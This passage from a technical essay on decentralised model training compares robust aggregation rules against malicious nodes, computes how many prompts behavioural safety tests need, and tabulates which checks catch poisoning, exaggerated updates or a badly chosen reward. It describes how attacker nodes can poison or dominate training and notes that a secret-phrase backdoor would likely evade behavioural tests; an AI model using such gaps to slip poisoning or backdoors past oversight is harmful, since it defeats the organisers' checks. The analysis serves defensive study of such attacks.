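In the example, the model settles at 2 with a clipping radius of 3, and at 4 with a radius of 6 or more. With a tiny radius it settles near 0, as it does with the median. The organisers need a radius large enough to allow for differences between honest nodes but small enough to limit an attack. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that clipping can fail when the nodes' data differ greatly and many updates are outliers.

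Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, tested several rules for combining updates from 20 honest nodes. The nodes trained on handwritten digits, some of which were much rarer than others. One rule, the geometric median, finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Another, Krum, selects the single update closest to its neighbours.

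| Rule | Accuracy, nodes with similar data | Accuracy, nodes with different data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% |

The models trained with the three rules that scored below 90 percent had learned only the two or three most common digits. Clipping did as well as the mean, as it does in the five-node example when the radius is large enough.

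A better rule can't remove the problem entirely. Suppose nine nodes send updates that point to an optimum of 0, and a tenth sends one that points to 10. If the tenth node is honest, the optimum of the stated objective is 1. If its update is false, the optimum for the honest nodes is 0. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so any answer it gives is off by at least 0.5 in one of them.

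Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. The smallest squared error a server can guarantee for the combined update grows in proportion to δρ², where δ is the share of bad nodes and ρ² measures how far apart the honest updates are. They also show that the model can still reach the exact optimum when the differences between honest updates are mild, or when it is large enough to fit every node's data. *LEAN* (2026) avoids the problem by assuming all participants are honest.

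### Bucketing and its price

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. The server shuffles the updates into small groups, averages each group and applies the median or another robust rule to the averages. With groups of two in the five-node example, the leftover node forms its own group. The median of the three group averages then moves the model toward 5 in 80 percent of shuffles and toward 0 in the rest. Because the server reshuffles every round, the model hovers around 4, the stated optimum, if the steps are small.

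The match is not exact in general. If only one of the five nodes has its optimum at 10, the median still points to 0 in every shuffle, while the mean is 2. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that bucketing isn't guaranteed to bring the updates closer together in every round. Bucketing also increases the share of bad inputs, since one bad node spoils its whole group. One bad node in five becomes one bad group in three, and two bad nodes can spoil a majority of the groups. *Fixing by Mixing* reports lower errors from averaging each update with its nearest neighbours.

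Hospital networks are often too small for these methods. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested eight aggregation rules on three medical datasets, each divided among four or six hospitals or regions. Krum needs at least five nodes to tolerate one bad node, and bucketing is impossible with four. The median and clipping discounted whichever participant sent the most unusual updates. On the heart-disease data this was the smallest hospital, but on the two cancer datasets the rules tended to penalise larger participants.

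Weighting nodes by how much data they hold can also let one node control the result. A node with more than half the weight always determines a weighted median, and one centre held 53.4 percent of the skin-cancer images. Malkani ran each test again without the attacker, to separate the harm done by the attack from the loss of that centre's honest data. When the largest centre attacked, weighted versions of the median and similar rules lost 16 to 25 percentage points to the attack itself. Rules that counted every centre equally lost only 2 to 4 points to the attack, and another 8 to 10 because the centre's honest data were missing.

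A robust rule can also do more harm than the behaviour it prevents. In the earlier game with four nodes, node 1 raised F from 2.47 to 2.62 by tripling its gradient. If the server takes the median (the average of the middle two gradients), node 1 gains nothing by tripling, because the model settles at 0.75 either way. But F is then 2.84.

These rules are much safer when nodes train on similar data, as they do in Gauntlet. Lidin and colleagues justify scaling all updates to the same length by assuming that every node holds a random part of one dataset. In the five-node example, this scaling would let three nodes outweigh the other two in every round, and the model would again end at 0.

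### How many prompts a behavioural test needs

A behavioural test can reveal a goal gap, which recomputation and robust aggregation can't do because they don't compare the model with what the organisers wanted. At each checkpoint, the organisers give the model a set of prompts and count the acceptable answers. Small changes in the count are hard to distinguish from chance.

Suppose a model correctly refuses 99.0 percent of dangerous requests at one checkpoint, and the organisers want to notice if this falls to 98.5 percent at a later one. They accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall. A standard two-sided test with separate prompts for each checkpoint then needs

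n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts per checkpoint. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent and 0.84 from the 80 percent. The result is

7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 7,700.

Larger changes take far fewer prompts to detect. The last row of the table uses the fall in safe responses that Ye and colleagues found when three of ten nodes held unsafe examples.

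| Change in the success rate | Prompts per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 99.0% to 98.5% | 7,700 |
| 99% to 98% | 2,300 |
| 99% to 95% | 280 |
| 66% to 26% | 20 |

With 500 prompts per checkpoint, the organisers would detect the fall to 98.5 percent only about one time in ten. Finding no change is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed, unless the organisers also report how small a change the test could have detected.

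The prompts must also be independent. If the 7,700 prompts were 100 requests in 77 wordings each, and results for different wordings of the same request had a correlation of 0.1, the set would give about as much information as 900 independent prompts. If the program that judges the answers is wrong 1 percent of the time, the organisers need more prompts, about 14,200 per checkpoint.

Testing both checkpoints on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, because most answers won't change. For example, if responses change from a correct refusal to a wrong answer on 0.7 percent of prompts and the other way on 0.2 percent, about 2,800 prompts are enough to detect the difference.

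Testing many checkpoints leads to more false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. To limit these, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, which gives each test a level of 0.25 percent. Each test then needs about 14,700 prompts, or roughly 295,000 in total for 20 checkpoints.

Gradual drift is easy to miss if the organisers compare each checkpoint only with the one before. If the fall of half a point is spread evenly over 20 checkpoints, each checkpoint falls by only 0.025 points, and detecting that would take about 2.5 million prompts per checkpoint. Comparing every checkpoint with the original avoids this problem.

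Even a clear fall in a test score doesn't identify the cause. The nodes might hold unsafe data, the effective weights might have shifted, or the same training in a data centre might have had the same effect. A test also covers only the behaviour that its prompts bring out, so it will probably miss a backdoor that only a secret phrase triggers.

### What each check can catch

| Source of drift | Recomputation | TOPLOC | Median or clipping | Behavioural tests |
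|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal work | Confirms step counts but doesn't correct the weights | No | No, and can add a bias of its own | Only if each group has its own test prompts |
| Rounding | Verde removes differences between machines; proof-of-learning tolerates them | Can catch a less precise number format but accepts ordinary differences | Limits large errors but can miss small, repeated ones | Only once behaviour has changed measurably |
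| Exaggerated updates | Yes, if the verifier can see the data | No | Limits their effect, but can move the model away from the stated optimum | Only if some group's results get noticeably worse |
| Poisoning | Yes if the organisers assigned the data, but not if a node's own data are harmful | Catches a swapped model or a clearly altered prompt, but not harmful training data | Unreliable when honest data differ, and largely failed in Ye and colleagues' tests | Yes, if the prompts bring out the harmful behaviour |
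| Badly chosen reward | No | No | No | Yes, if the test measures what the organisers wanted |
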